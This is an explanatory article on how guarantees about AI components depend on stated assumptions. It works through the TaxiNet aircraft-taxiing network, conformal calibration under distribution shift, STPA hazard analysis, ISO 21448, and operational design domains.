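# Assumptions, Risks and Operating Regions in the Verification of AI Systems

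## What a guarantee about an AI component depends on

Verification means establishing that a system has a stated property, such as that a program never divides by zero or that an aircraft under automatic control never leaves the taxiway. Testing establishes this for the cases tried, while formal verification aims to prove it mathematically for every case. Both get harder when the system contains an AI component, a part (usually a neural network) whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote.

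Results of either kind hold only under certain conditions, for example that the camera works, that the light is roughly what it was when engineers collected the training images, and that the network's error stays under some bound. When a condition fails, the result no longer applies, and people may well not notice. Much of the work on verifying AI systems therefore goes into finding these conditions, writing them down precisely enough to check, mapping the situations in which the system is safe, and building monitors that raise an alarm when a condition fails.

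### What a verifier needs

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the standard procedure. An engineer gives a verification program a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. The program answers yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a concrete run in which the property fails. Computer scientists write the question of whether a system M satisfies a property P as M ⊨ P. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) explains that the property normally begins with "for all", as in "for all integers x, the program returns a positive integer". A proof can cover infinitely many cases, which testing cannot do. Where the environment matters, Wing writes E, M ⊨ P to make the assumptions about it explicit.

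For ordinary software, P can usually be written down precisely. A few lines of logic can fully specify that a sorting program must return the items it received in sorted order. For a network that recognises pedestrians, the requirement "for every image that contains a pedestrian, report a pedestrian" is easy to state in English, but a verifier would need a mathematical definition of which grids of pixels contain a pedestrian, and anyone who had that definition would not need the network.

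Conventional software can reach very high reliability because specifications exist for it, but learned models have none. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) attributes this gap to engineers using machine learning for functions they cannot program themselves. The paper repeats a slogan of the field, "data is the new specification". Data is an incomplete specification, however, because it gives the right answers only for the examples it contains.

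Wing proposes adding the data to the formula, giving D, M ⊨ P, where D covers both the available data and data the model has not yet received. One cannot require P to hold for every possible distribution of data, since no network works on arbitrary input. Someone therefore has to specify which distributions P must hold for, and that specification is a claim about data nobody has seen. Wing acknowledges this circularity and suggests either checking the description of D separately with statistical tools or starting from a description small enough for a person to inspect.

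Seshia and colleagues recommend formally specifying the whole system instead of the AI component. For example, the requirement "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" has an exact meaning and does not refer to pedestrians or pixels.

### TaxiNet

Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental system for steering an aircraft on the ground, for a programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency. A neural network estimates two numbers from each picture taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. These are the cross-track error, which is the distance in metres between the aircraft and the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A hand-written controller uses the estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. This cycle is called a closed loop. A bad estimate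 leads to a bad steering command, which changes the aircraft's position and therefore the next picture.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analysed a version of the network with 24 layers. The researchers' industrial partner provided two safety properties. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centreline, because beyond that it has left the taxiway, and its heading error must never exceed 35 degrees, because it is hard to manoeuvre back from such an angle. An aircraft at the angle limit has little time to correct its course. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which includes a smaller network for the same task, puts the taxi speed at 5 metres a second. At that speed, an aircraft with a 35-degree heading error would drift sideways at 5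 × sin 35°, or nearly 2.9 metres a second, and get from the centreline to the edge of the taxiway in under three seconds.

Both properties concern the aircraft and don't mention the network, an approach that Seshia and colleagues recommend. The task is still used as a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes an image-based taxiing controller.

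### From the model to the aircraft

When a verifier returns yes, the result applies to a model of a system, such as an aircraft, and not to the aircraft that carries passengers. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery, offers definitions that distinguish the model from the real system. These definitions start from four ingredients.

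| Letter | Meaning | In the case of TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|
| w | the real system | the aircraft with its camera and computer |
| e | the conditions it meets in operation | light, weather, surface markings |
| m | the model that engineers analyse | a description of how the aircraft steers and moves |
| x | material from the design stage | training images, calibration records, the trained network |

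Together they form a configuration, u = (w, e, m, x), which here describes one aircraft on one afternoon and the model and data used to argue that the aircraft is safe.

An *abstract guarantee*, Ĝ, is a property of m and x alone, so a theorem prover can settle it without field tests. An *operational guarantee*, G, is a falsifiable statement about w and e, for example, that this aircraft stays within 8 metres of the line in these conditions. An *assumption*, A, is a statement about the whole configuration that could be true or false. Li and colleagues excluded phrases such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" from their survey because there is no meaningful way to violate them.

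Their rule connects the three:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The formula means that if the model and its data satisfy G-hat, and the configuration satisfies A, then the real system in its real environment satisfies G.

Păsăreanu and colleagues provide a small example. They modelled TaxiNet's controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite set of states and replaced the network with a stand-in that always reports the true position. A model checker, a program that explores every state the model can reach, found no path to a state outside the limits, so Ĝ holds. The rule yields a conclusion about a real aircraft only if A includes at least the assumptions that the aircraft moves as the model does and that the network is always right, to the resolution of the model, which nobody believes about a neural network.

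### Safe, unsafe, undetermined

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, ran an earlier version of TaxiNet in a flight simulator more than 4,000 times, for 30 seconds each, with random starting positions, times of day and weather. They set a stricter limit than 8 metres, requiring the aircraft to be within 1.5 metres of the centreline after 10 seconds at most and to stay there. The aircraft met this requirement in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When they repeated the failures they had found, feeding the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, every run met the requirement, which showed that the network's errors had caused the failures.

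Strictly speaking, the assumption of perfect perception was false in all of those runs, since no network estimates a position exactly. More than half of them still went well. This is consistent with the rule of Li and colleagues, which guarantees a result only when its assumptions hold. Violating an assumption removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that the system is dangerous.

A region, meaning any set of inputs, states or conditions, can therefore have one of three labels. It is *safe* if a sound argument covers it and the assumptions of that argument hold there. It is *unsafe* if there is evidence of failure, such as a run that ends on the grass. Otherwise it is *undetermined*, which describes how far the analysis has got, not how risky the region is. Further analysis can change this label to safe or unsafe.

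An "unsafe" result also needs careful interpretation, because a counterexample in a model does not establish that the real aircraft would fail. Engineers usually design the model of the environment to include more behaviour than can really occur. A proof of safety in that model therefore covers all real behaviour, but a counterexample may depend on a situation that never arises. Seshia and colleagues warn that, for a car in city traffic, such spurious counterexamples could become so numerous that verification would be useless. The region remains undetermined until somebody reproduces the counterexample in a faithful simulator or on the tarmac.

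Li and colleagues' introduction calls an assumption a "necessary condition" for a guarantee to hold, but their rule uses it as part of a *sufficient* condition. For example, a loud, working alarm clock set for seven is sufficient to wake a sleeper at seven, but it is not necessary, because a neighbour's barking dog could also wake them. Having fallen asleep is necessary for waking, but not sufficient. If the clock is broken, the sleeper may still wake at seven, but there is no longer a good reason to count on it.

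Li and colleagues can be read charitably as meaning that the assumption is necessary *for the argument*. Without it, the proof no longer applies to the real aircraft, which may still be safe for some other reason. Seshia and colleagues instead refer to assumptions "sufficient to guarantee" the property, and ideally want the weakest such set, the one that restricts the environment least. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute a weakest assumption for TaxiNet that is both necessary and sufficient within their model.

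An operator who believes that the assumptions are necessary for safety will treat every violation as an accident in progress. Believing that one satisfied assumption is enough is probably worse, because the guarantee applies only when all of them hold, including any that nobody wrote down.

### A threshold from 99 examples

Perfect perception is out of reach, so engineers look for an error bound that the network can meet. Conformal calibration, the central step of conformal prediction, is one way to calculate this bound. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure, which for TaxiNet would work as follows.

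An engineer can bound the network's error using 99 images that were not used in training and for which someone has measured the aircraft's true position. Each image gets a score, here the gap in metres between the estimated and the true distance from the centreline. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the 95th as the bound. If it is 0.6 metres, the chance that the network's error on a new image is 0.6 metres or less is at least 95%.

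The proof does not depend on how the network works. The new score and the 99 old ones make 100 scores, ranked from smallest to largest. If nothing sets the new score apart from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it takes one of the first 95 places, which has a probability of 95%. Ties can only raise this probability. In general, with n scores and a tolerated miss rate α, the threshold is the score in place ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounded up as the brackets indicate, which here is 100 × 0.95 = 95. With fewer than 19 scores, the formula gives a place beyond the end of the list, so the method has no finite threshold at the 95% level.

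The guarantee holds even if the network is very inaccurate, but it is then of little use, because the threshold is 6 metres instead of 0.6.

The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 images that somebody might have collected, and a real project has only one. By the formula that Angelopoulos and Bates give for this spread, about one set in twenty yields a threshold that covers 91% of new cases or fewer. Coverage varies less with larger sets. With 1,000 scores and a target of 90%, it is typically between 88% and 92%. The 95% also averages over different kinds of images. If one image in twenty shows the aircraft's own shadow, a threshold could fail for every shadow, hold for every other image, and still cover 95%. Finally, the guarantee is for a single new image. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 300 in half a minute, so a 5% miss rate means 15 pictures with an error above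 the threshold.

### When old and new cases differ

The proof assumed that nothing sets the new score apart, a condition called exchangeability. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines scores as exchangeable when reordering them does not change their joint distribution, which is the probability of each possible combination of values. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable, so the last card is no more likely to be high than the first. For a guarantee about one particular calibration set, the paper relies on a stronger condition, that the scores are drawn independently from the same distribution.

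Exchangeability can be true or false of a given aircraft on a given day, so it is an assumption in the sense defined above. Li and colleagues illustrate their definition with "no distribution shift" because it involves all four letters. The observations that the real system and its environment generate must follow the same distribution as the data behind the model.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was built on and the data it receives in use. Rahaman and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, observe that the two rarely match, and that safety guarantees based on conformal prediction fail when they differ. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists common causes. The inputs may change while the right answer for each input stays the same (covariate shift), the mix of right answers may change (label shift), or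 conditions may drift with time. The data may also depend on the system's own earlier outputs, as happens in any closed loop. For example, TaxiNet's steering determines which images it receives next. If the aircraft wanders towards the edge of the taxiway, the next pictures are taken from there, and such pictures may be rare among the 99, even if the weather has not changed.

The simulator runs by Fremont and colleagues include a simpler kind of shift. The network performed well in the late morning. From shortly after noon, the aircraft's shadow moved across the image, and on cloudless afternoons performance fluctuated. The fluctuations disappeared when the researchers turned off shadow rendering. If someone had calibrated on 99 late-morning images, the threshold would have been small, and its guarantee would no longer have applied by three in the afternoon.

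The amount of coverage lost under distribution shift varies widely. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained classifiers for eight tasks on supply-chain records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July, and tested them on records from after July, when the pandemic was well under way. The method returned a set of possible answers for each record. Coverage is the share of these sets that contain the right answer, and the target was 90%. Coverage fell from 90.8% to 13.7% on the task of predicting payment terms but stayed at 99.9% on the task of predicting the sales office. On the other six tasks, it fell by between 8.5 and 71.6 percentage points.

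All eight tasks had gone through the same disruption. Three standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in every one, but the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to the coverage lost (a rank correlation of at most 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The models were decision trees working on tables of business records, so the percentages are not evidence about a wing-mounted camera. But an analyst who knew only that exchangeability had failed would have had to label all eight tasks undetermined, even though the shift was harmless for one of them and ruinous for another.

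One can assume a limited shift instead of no shift at all. Lee cites a result by Barber and colleagues (2023) that limits the loss of coverage to the total variation distance between the old and new scores, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If that distance is at most 0.03, a 95% threshold still covers at least 92% of new cases. The guarantee then depends on the 0.03 limit, which someone has to justify for future afternoons from which there are no images yet.

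## From hazards to a list of assumptions

Engineers decide what a guarantee should assume, such as a limit on distribution shift or on the network's error, through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Some methods start from the system's parts and trace how a broken part affects the whole system. Others start from the harm and work back to its causes. These suit a system containing a neural network better, because a network can cause harm without breaking.

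### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst first lists a system's components, then writes down each way a component can fail and traces what that failure would do to the whole system. An entry for TaxiNet's camera might describe how a cracked lens would distort the picture the network receives, making the position estimate wrong and causing the aircraft to wander. Analysts often score each entry for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and deal with the worst first. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists FMEA among the basic tools of safety-critical design.

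The method can miss accidents in which nothing breaks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Sensors on its landing legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could shut down the descent engines, but they also produced false signals while the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

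When a shadow causes TaxiNet's network to produce a wrong estimate, the network has not broken, because it still computes exactly the function that training produced. An analyst could list "wrong estimate" as a failure mode, but that entry would not show when wrong estimates occur or which ones matter.

### Losses, hazards and the control loop

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when a controller, human or machine, gives a command that is wrong for the situation, or when the system does not carry out a correct one.

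The analysis begins with losses, which are whatever the system's stakeholders refuse to accept. For TaxiNet these would include injury to people and damage to the aircraft. The analyst then looks for hazards, which Leveson and Thomas define as system states or conditions that lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. An aircraft off its taxiway is one of their examples. It may roll harmlessly over grass, but a ditch or a parked fuel truck in its path will lead to a loss. Low sun is not a hazard in this sense because engineers cannot control it, and neither is a cracked lens, because it is only a possible cause of a hazard. The handbook recommends listing at most seven to ten hazards and describing them without naming components.

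Negating each hazard gives a constraint. "The aircraft is more than 8 metres from the centreline" becomes "the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline", which is one of the two properties that Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed. Because the constraint does not refer to any component, engineers can keep it when they change the components. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a small simulated robot instead of the aircraft, and a different network, but still defines failure as deviating too far from the centreline in distance or angle.

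The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of which controllers command what and what information they get back. For TaxiNet, this is the closed loop of camera, network, controller and aircraft. The network's two numbers make up the controller's *process model*, STPA's term for a controller's information about what it controls. The hand-written controller has nothing to check these numbers against, whereas a pilot steering by eye would also feel the tyres bump on grass and remember where the line was a second ago.

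In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) analyses a lander crash like that of the Mars Polar Lander in the same terms. A false touchdown signal changes the process model to "on the ground", and the command to disable the thruster would have been correct if the lander had been on the ground.

### Steering left when already left of centre

Leveson and Thomas call a command an *unsafe control action* if it leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. They distinguish four ways this can happen.

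| How a command can be unsafe | Example for TaxiNet |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The aircraft drifts left and the controller keeps the wheels straight |
| The controller gives it | The controller steers left when the aircraft is already left of the centreline |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller steers back only when the aircraft is a metre from the edge |
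| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The controller holds a right turn until the aircraft has crossed the line and is heading off the other side |

The analyst has to describe the context precisely, since a command that was unsafe in every context would never have been built in. TaxiNet's steering law shows how much precision this takes. *SAVER* (2024), which presents a toolbox for the probabilistic verification of neural networks, gives the law as

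φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the estimated cross-track error in metres, θ the estimated heading error in degrees, and φ the steering angle. Let positive numbers mean "left" throughout. If the aircraft is 3 metres left of the line and parallel to it, the law gives −0.74 × 3, or a turn of 2.2 degrees to the right. If it is 1 metre left but pointing 10 degrees right, the law gives −0.74 + 4.4, or 3.7 degrees to the left. That is the correct command, because the aircraft is about to cross the line and needs to straighten up.

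Steering left when the aircraft is already left of the centreline is therefore sometimes correct. The unsafe action is to steer left when the aircraft is left of the centreline and is not pointing back towards it. The context must also describe the aircraft's true state. An analyst who writes "steers left when the estimate is wrong" has put a cause into the description of the action, and will then overlook its other causes.

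### From a cause to a checkable condition

The last step is to work backwards from the unsafe action to *causal scenarios*, complete accounts of how it could happen. The controller's hardware may fail, its algorithm may be flawed, another controller may give it a bad instruction, or its process model may be wrong. The analyst also looks for reasons a correct command could have no effect, such as a slow actuator or tyres sliding on a wet surface. Leveson and Thomas warn that a bare list of factors ("shadow", "slow actuator") is not enough, because it does not show how the factors combine.

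Suppose a shadow crosses the centreline on a cloudless afternoon. The network mistakes the edge of the shadow for the line and reports that the aircraft is 3 metres right of centre, when it is 3 metres left. The controller therefore steers 2.2 degrees left instead of right. The confusion of left and right is invented for this example, but the runs by Fremont and colleagues did show that the aircraft's shadow made the network perform worse.

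The harm this does depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the cross-track estimate keeps the wrong sign while the heading estimate stays correct. The controller then keeps turning the aircraft left until 0.44θ equals 0.74p. At 3 metres from the line, this happens at a heading of 5 degrees to the left, and the angle grows as the aircraft drifts outwards. At the taxi speed of 5 metres a second, an aircraft that starts parallel to the line needs at least six and a half seconds to reach the 8-metre limit. One bad picture in that time would hardly matter, but a shadow that stays in view for ten seconds could take the aircraft off the taxiway.

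A bound on the network's error rules out the unsafe action for much of the taxiway. Suppose the cross-track estimate is never wrong by more than a metres and the heading estimate never by more than b degrees. The aircraft is p metres left of the line and points straight ahead or further left. In the worst case, the network reports a distance of p − a and a heading of b degrees to the right. The controller still does not steer left as long as 0.74(p − a) ≥ 0.44b, which simplifies to

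p ≥ a + 0.59b

With errors of at most 1 metre and 5 degrees, the right-hand side is about 4 metres. When the aircraft is further than that from the line, the controller cannot steer it further out. In this formula, a 5-degree heading error has the same effect as a 3-metre distance error, so an engineer who tested only the distance estimate would miss the larger source of error.

The resulting assumption might be that, with the sun more than 30 degrees above the horizon, the network's estimates are within 1 metre and 5 degrees of the truth. Somebody with a camera and a surveyor's measurements could check this. The assumption needs a test or proof that the estimates stay within this bound throughout the stated range of lighting, including in pictures with a shadow on the line. It also needs a separate proof that the bound is tight enough to keep the aircraft on the taxiway. The inequality above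 does not prove that, because an aircraft 4 metres out and pointing 30 degrees left may leave the taxiway even if the controller steers correctly from then on.

The assumption needs to state a range of positions and headings as well as the lighting. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) maps TaxiNet's error across positions and headings in a flight simulator. The error was unusually high for some combinations of the two near the runway's edges, and in one simulated run the controller steered the aircraft off the runway. The off-centre camera caused further failures.

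Another scenario is a noisy camera. *SAVER* added random noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 metres off the line, with a heading error of 10 degrees. The requirement was that the aircraft be within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres of taxiing, with a probability of at least 90%. After 381 simulator runs, which took two hours, *SAVER* concluded that the aircraft could not meet this requirement. TaxiNet's list should therefore include the assumption that the camera is free of such noise.

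Leveson and Thomas recommend recording, for each assumption, how and when somebody will check it and what to do if it turns out to be false. For TaxiNet, the list could begin like this.

| Assumption | Check | When | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates are within 1 metre and 5 degrees in the stated lighting | Compare estimates with surveyed positions | Before first use and after every retraining | Narrow the range of lighting or retrain |
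| The sun is more than 30 degrees above the horizon | Calculate its height from the date, time and place | Before each taxi run | The pilot steers |
| The aircraft starts within 3 metres of the line | Measure the position without using the network | Before the controller takes over | The pilot steers |
| The camera picture is free of pixel noise | Photograph a test pattern | At each inspection | Replace the camera |

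The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany shows what can happen when nobody is responsible for checking a design's assumptions. Both the cockpit warning system and the ground controller can tell a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and their instructions can conflict. The designers had assumed that pilots would then follow the cockpit system, that airlines would train them to do so, and that two controllers would be on duty. Nobody had ever checked whether pilots had ignored the cockpit system before. Leveson and Thomas report that the airline involved had not given the training for a long time, and that the Swiss control centre had for some time staffed nights with fewer than two controllers.

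### Harm without a fault: ISO 21448

In the shadow scenario, the camera, the network, the controller and the steering all work as designed. Bensalem and colleagues explain that established safety standards, such as ISO 26262 for cars, concentrate on malfunctions. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, either because performance is limited or because the specification is incomplete or wrong. Its concepts apply equally well to an aircraft on the ground.

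A *triggering condition* is a circumstance in the environment that turns such a weakness into hazardous behaviour. TaxiNet's weakness with shadows is already present at ten in the morning, but it has no effect until the sun moves round. Causal scenarios are a good source of triggering conditions, because writing one requires explaining why the estimate goes wrong at a particular moment.

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether anybody has identified them and whether they are hazardous.

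| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Taxiing in late-morning light | Taxiing on a cloudless afternoon with a shadow on the line |
| Unknown | An unfamiliar colour of tarmac that would make no difference | A circumstance nobody has thought of that would send the aircraft off the taxiway |

A scenario is "known" once somebody has identified it, even if nobody has analysed it. For example, taxiing at dusk in the rain may be on the engineers' list while the corresponding region is still undetermined.

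Scenarios move between the areas as evidence comes in. A simulator run, an incident or a reproduced causal scenario can move a case from unknown and hazardous to known and hazardous. To move it to known and not hazardous, engineers must change something, for example by retraining the network or forbidding its use on cloudless afternoons, and then show by test or proof that the change works. Successful tests in new conditions move harmless cases from unknown to known. Evidence can also reverse an earlier judgment, for example when an accident occurs in conditions that engineers had considered safe.

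Nobody can measure the unknown hazardous area directly, because counting its scenarios would mean identifying them, and they would then be known. A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, provides an indirect estimate. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before as roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 1,000 taxi runs have produced twelve kinds of hazardous event, four of which occurred only once, the chance that the next run brings a new kind is about 4 in 1,000. The formula doesn't predict what the new event will be or how bad. It also requires future runs to resemble past ones, so distribution shift can invalidate it just as it invalidates a conformal threshold.

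ISO published the standard in full in 2022, after a provisional version in 2019. In December 2024 it added ISO/PAS 8800, which supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with guidance on the AI elements in road vehicles, including the data for training and testing them. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, instead requires a safety case, which the National Academies describe as a set of claims, each backed by evidence and reasoning. Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that the existing guidelines and standards offered only high-level principles and left the concrete methods to interpretation.

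### What published guarantees leave unstated

Researchers who prove guarantees also depend on assumptions, but they often leave them scattered through their papers. Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on assurance during operation. They looked for wording such as "assume", "provided that" and "subject to", and recorded each guarantee, its assumptions and any stated consequence of violating them. They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

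They then labelled each assumption by subject, using 14 tags refined on a pilot batch. An assumption could have several tags, and the total came to 637. They coded between 10% and 20% of the sample twice to check consistency.

| Category | Share of tags | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The model is accurate; the network is smooth |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Other vehicles behave in certain ways; a simulator is correct |
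| Physical | 18.7% | The system starts in a certain region; the brakes can deliver the required force |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Sensor noise is limited; the detector misses few pedestrians |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags. Perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees of performance or feasibility (that a workable plan exists). This is surprising, since a missed obstacle can clearly cause an accident.

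Li and colleagues found few assumptions about neural networks behind any kind of guarantee. Those they did find were mostly about training or smoothness, such as a Lipschitz bound, which limits how far the output can move when the input changes by a given amount. Most papers treated the network as just another mathematical function in the model. When a guarantee from one of these papers fails in practice, it is hard to tell whether the network caused the failure.

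A paper by Yang and Ozay, highlighted in the survey, shows that sensing assumptions can be stated explicitly. Its safety guarantee holds only if no more than a stated number of measurements are missing from any window of fixed size. A similar condition would suit TaxiNet, where a run of wrong estimates does far more harm than the same number spread out.

Li and colleagues urge researchers to state limits on noise, delay and missed detections, and to show how the result changes when those limits do. For guarantees that involve chance, they propose a standard form:

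Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability covers runs of the system, and the outer one covers the data that engineers collect. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of the data sets they might have collected would give a system that keeps its guarantee in at least 95% of runs. Using two probabilities separates the risk of an unlucky run from the risk of an unlucky calibration set, which a single figure such as "95% safe" would combine.

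The survey's sample limits what one can conclude from these figures. Li and colleagues selected papers by keyword and kept only those with explicit guarantees, so the sample probably has too many papers on modelling and too few on perception or deployed systems. Coding by hand is subjective, and the broad "system abstraction" tag (35.5% of all tags) may include assumptions that belonged under perception. Authors may also have left assumptions out for lack of space. The shares also don't show how many of the papers needed a perception assumption at all, since a proof about a robot with a reliable position sensor can do without one. The survey is good evidence that published guarantees seldom state such assumptions, but weak evidence about what engineers in industry write down.

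### The objection that no list is complete

Even a careful list may omit a crucial assumption. Leveson and Thomas claim that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, which is plausible, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command can go wrong only in its content, timing or duration. But the contexts in which a command such as a left turn is unsafe can't all be listed, and an analyst can write down only those that come to mind.

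Learned components add to the difficulty. The National Academies point out that many of these systems work in open worlds, where they encounter new kinds of objects even within their intended operating conditions. The report also identifies an assumption so basic that few lists would include it, which is that the network responds smoothly, giving in-between answers for inputs that lie between its training examples. Safety depends on this assumption because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Smooth responses are difficult for some learning algorithms to achieve.

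If the list is missing an assumption, the rule of Li and colleagues no longer extends the guarantee to the real aircraft, which can leave the pavement even when every item on the list holds. A critic may fairly conclude that a proof based on an incomplete list proves nothing about the real aircraft.

Defenders of hazard analysis reply that the list is meant to be revised. Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every scenario the others found and many more. They also report that in some cases the analysts had not been told about an earlier accident, and only STPA identified its cause. Leveson invented STPA, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at STPA workshops, so independent comparisons would be useful. Even if the results are taken at face value, they show that STPA finds more scenarios than FMEA, not that it finds all of them.

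The better reply is that the analysis works back from a few hazards to their endless causes, and even a cause that nobody listed can do damage only through a hazard. If TaxiNet steers the aircraft off course because of fresh paint, or for a reason no analyst imagined, the aircraft still moves away from the centreline, and a position sensor independent of the network can detect this. Leveson and Thomas want every occurrence of a hazard to trigger a review of the whole safety process, including the analysis that failed to predict it. They concede that by then it may be too late to prevent a loss, which is a good reason to start a review when the aircraft is 4 metres from the line rather than 8.

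Engineers then use field data to revise the design. The National Academies describe a continuous loop in which engineers detect something new, collect training and test data on it, retrain the network and adapt the rest of the system. A retrained network is a new component, so the old evidence for its error bound no longer applies. The loop is also slow for rare events, since a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 taxi runs will probably not show up in the first 10,000.

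Field data also has to reach the people who maintain the list. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company whose engineers had established in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert and so could not contribute to an accident. The catalyst's composition and manufacture changed over the years, and it was involved in two explosions at the company's plants. The engineers who designed the company's next plant still assumed that the catalyst was inert, and that plant had a serious accident too.

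## Describing the conditions of operation

Each assumption listed for TaxiNet covers a single condition, such as the height of the sun, the starting position or image noise. People who test, approve or use the system also need to know which combinations of conditions it is meant to handle. Engineers specify these in an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is designed to function.

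### From roads to runways

The idea comes from driving automation, where a system that works well on motorways may be useless in a village. A carmaker might restrict such a system to motorways, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 130 kilometres an hour.

Aviation engineers specified operating conditions long before they used the term *operational design domain* (ODD). An aircraft's flight envelope specifies the combinations of altitude and speed at which the aircraft must fly properly. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) bases its definition of an ODD on the flight envelope. It uses *operational domain* for the conditions that the whole product must handle. When engineers divide the product into subsystems, each subsystem, including any learned component, has its own ODD, which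 is the part of the operational domain in which it must work.

Kaakai and colleagues argue that aviation can't simply adopt the car industry's standards, because aviation regulators work differently and demand stricter assurance, and because any new standard has to fit the ones aircraft makers already follow.

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, uses the same two levels. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, it acknowledges that aircraft designers have always recorded operating conditions, but considers the practice too informal and not detailed enough for AI. A description of a taxiing system might cover daylight and rain, but the network's own domain also needs limits on image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

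### Four regions that need not coincide

An ODD is a statement of what engineers intend. It is easy to confuse with three other regions.

| Region | A condition belongs to it if |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | the engineers' description includes it |
| Conditions actually met | it occurs in service |
| Training distribution | the training data samples it |
| Safe region | the system in fact avoids failure there |

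Suppose engineers specify TaxiNet for dry taxiways with the sun more than 30 degrees above the horizon, and they took all the training pictures in the late morning. Two o'clock on a cloudless June afternoon is inside the specified domain, because the sun is still high, and aircraft will taxi at that hour. But it is outside the training distribution, and it may also be outside the safe region because of the aircraft's shadow. An overcast afternoon with the sun at 25 degrees is outside the domain, yet the aircraft might steer well because there would be no shadow.

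Designers sometimes make the regions differ on purpose. EASA allows the network's domain to be narrower than the system's, for instance when the network performs badly in heavy rain and something else has to take over. In exceptional cases, one of the network's ranges may be wider than the system needs, because training on extra conditions can improve performance on the required ones.

### Parameters and relations

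A description of a domain has two parts. The *taxonomy* lists the parameters and their ranges, such as a taxi speed between 0 and 5 metres a second. The *ontology* states how the parameters constrain one another. For example, a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*).

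An example adapted from their paper shows the difference. Two parameters, x1 and x2, each range from 0 to 2 and must satisfy the relation x1 + x2 ≤ 2. The point (1.5, 1.5) is within both ranges but violates the relation, because its sum is 3. On a graph, the ranges form a square, and the relation reduces it to a triangle, so the ranges alone would admit twice the correct area. The error grows quickly with the number of parameters. For five parameters that each range from 0 to 2 and whose sum may not exceed 2, the ranges alone would admit 120 times the correct volume.

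A useful description of TaxiNet's operating conditions would make the limit on heading error depend on the aircraft's position. If the limits of 8 metres from the centreline and 35 degrees of heading error are treated as separate ranges, an aircraft 7 metres left of the line and pointing 30 degrees further left is within both. At 5 metres a second, it is drifting outwards at 2.5 metres a second and will reach the 8-metre limit in 0.4 seconds. The description would therefore allow a large heading error only near the line, or when the aircraft is pointing back towards it.

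Relations are much harder to write down than ranges. Christensen and colleagues consider some relations almost impossible to define in advance, such as those that depend on the weather.

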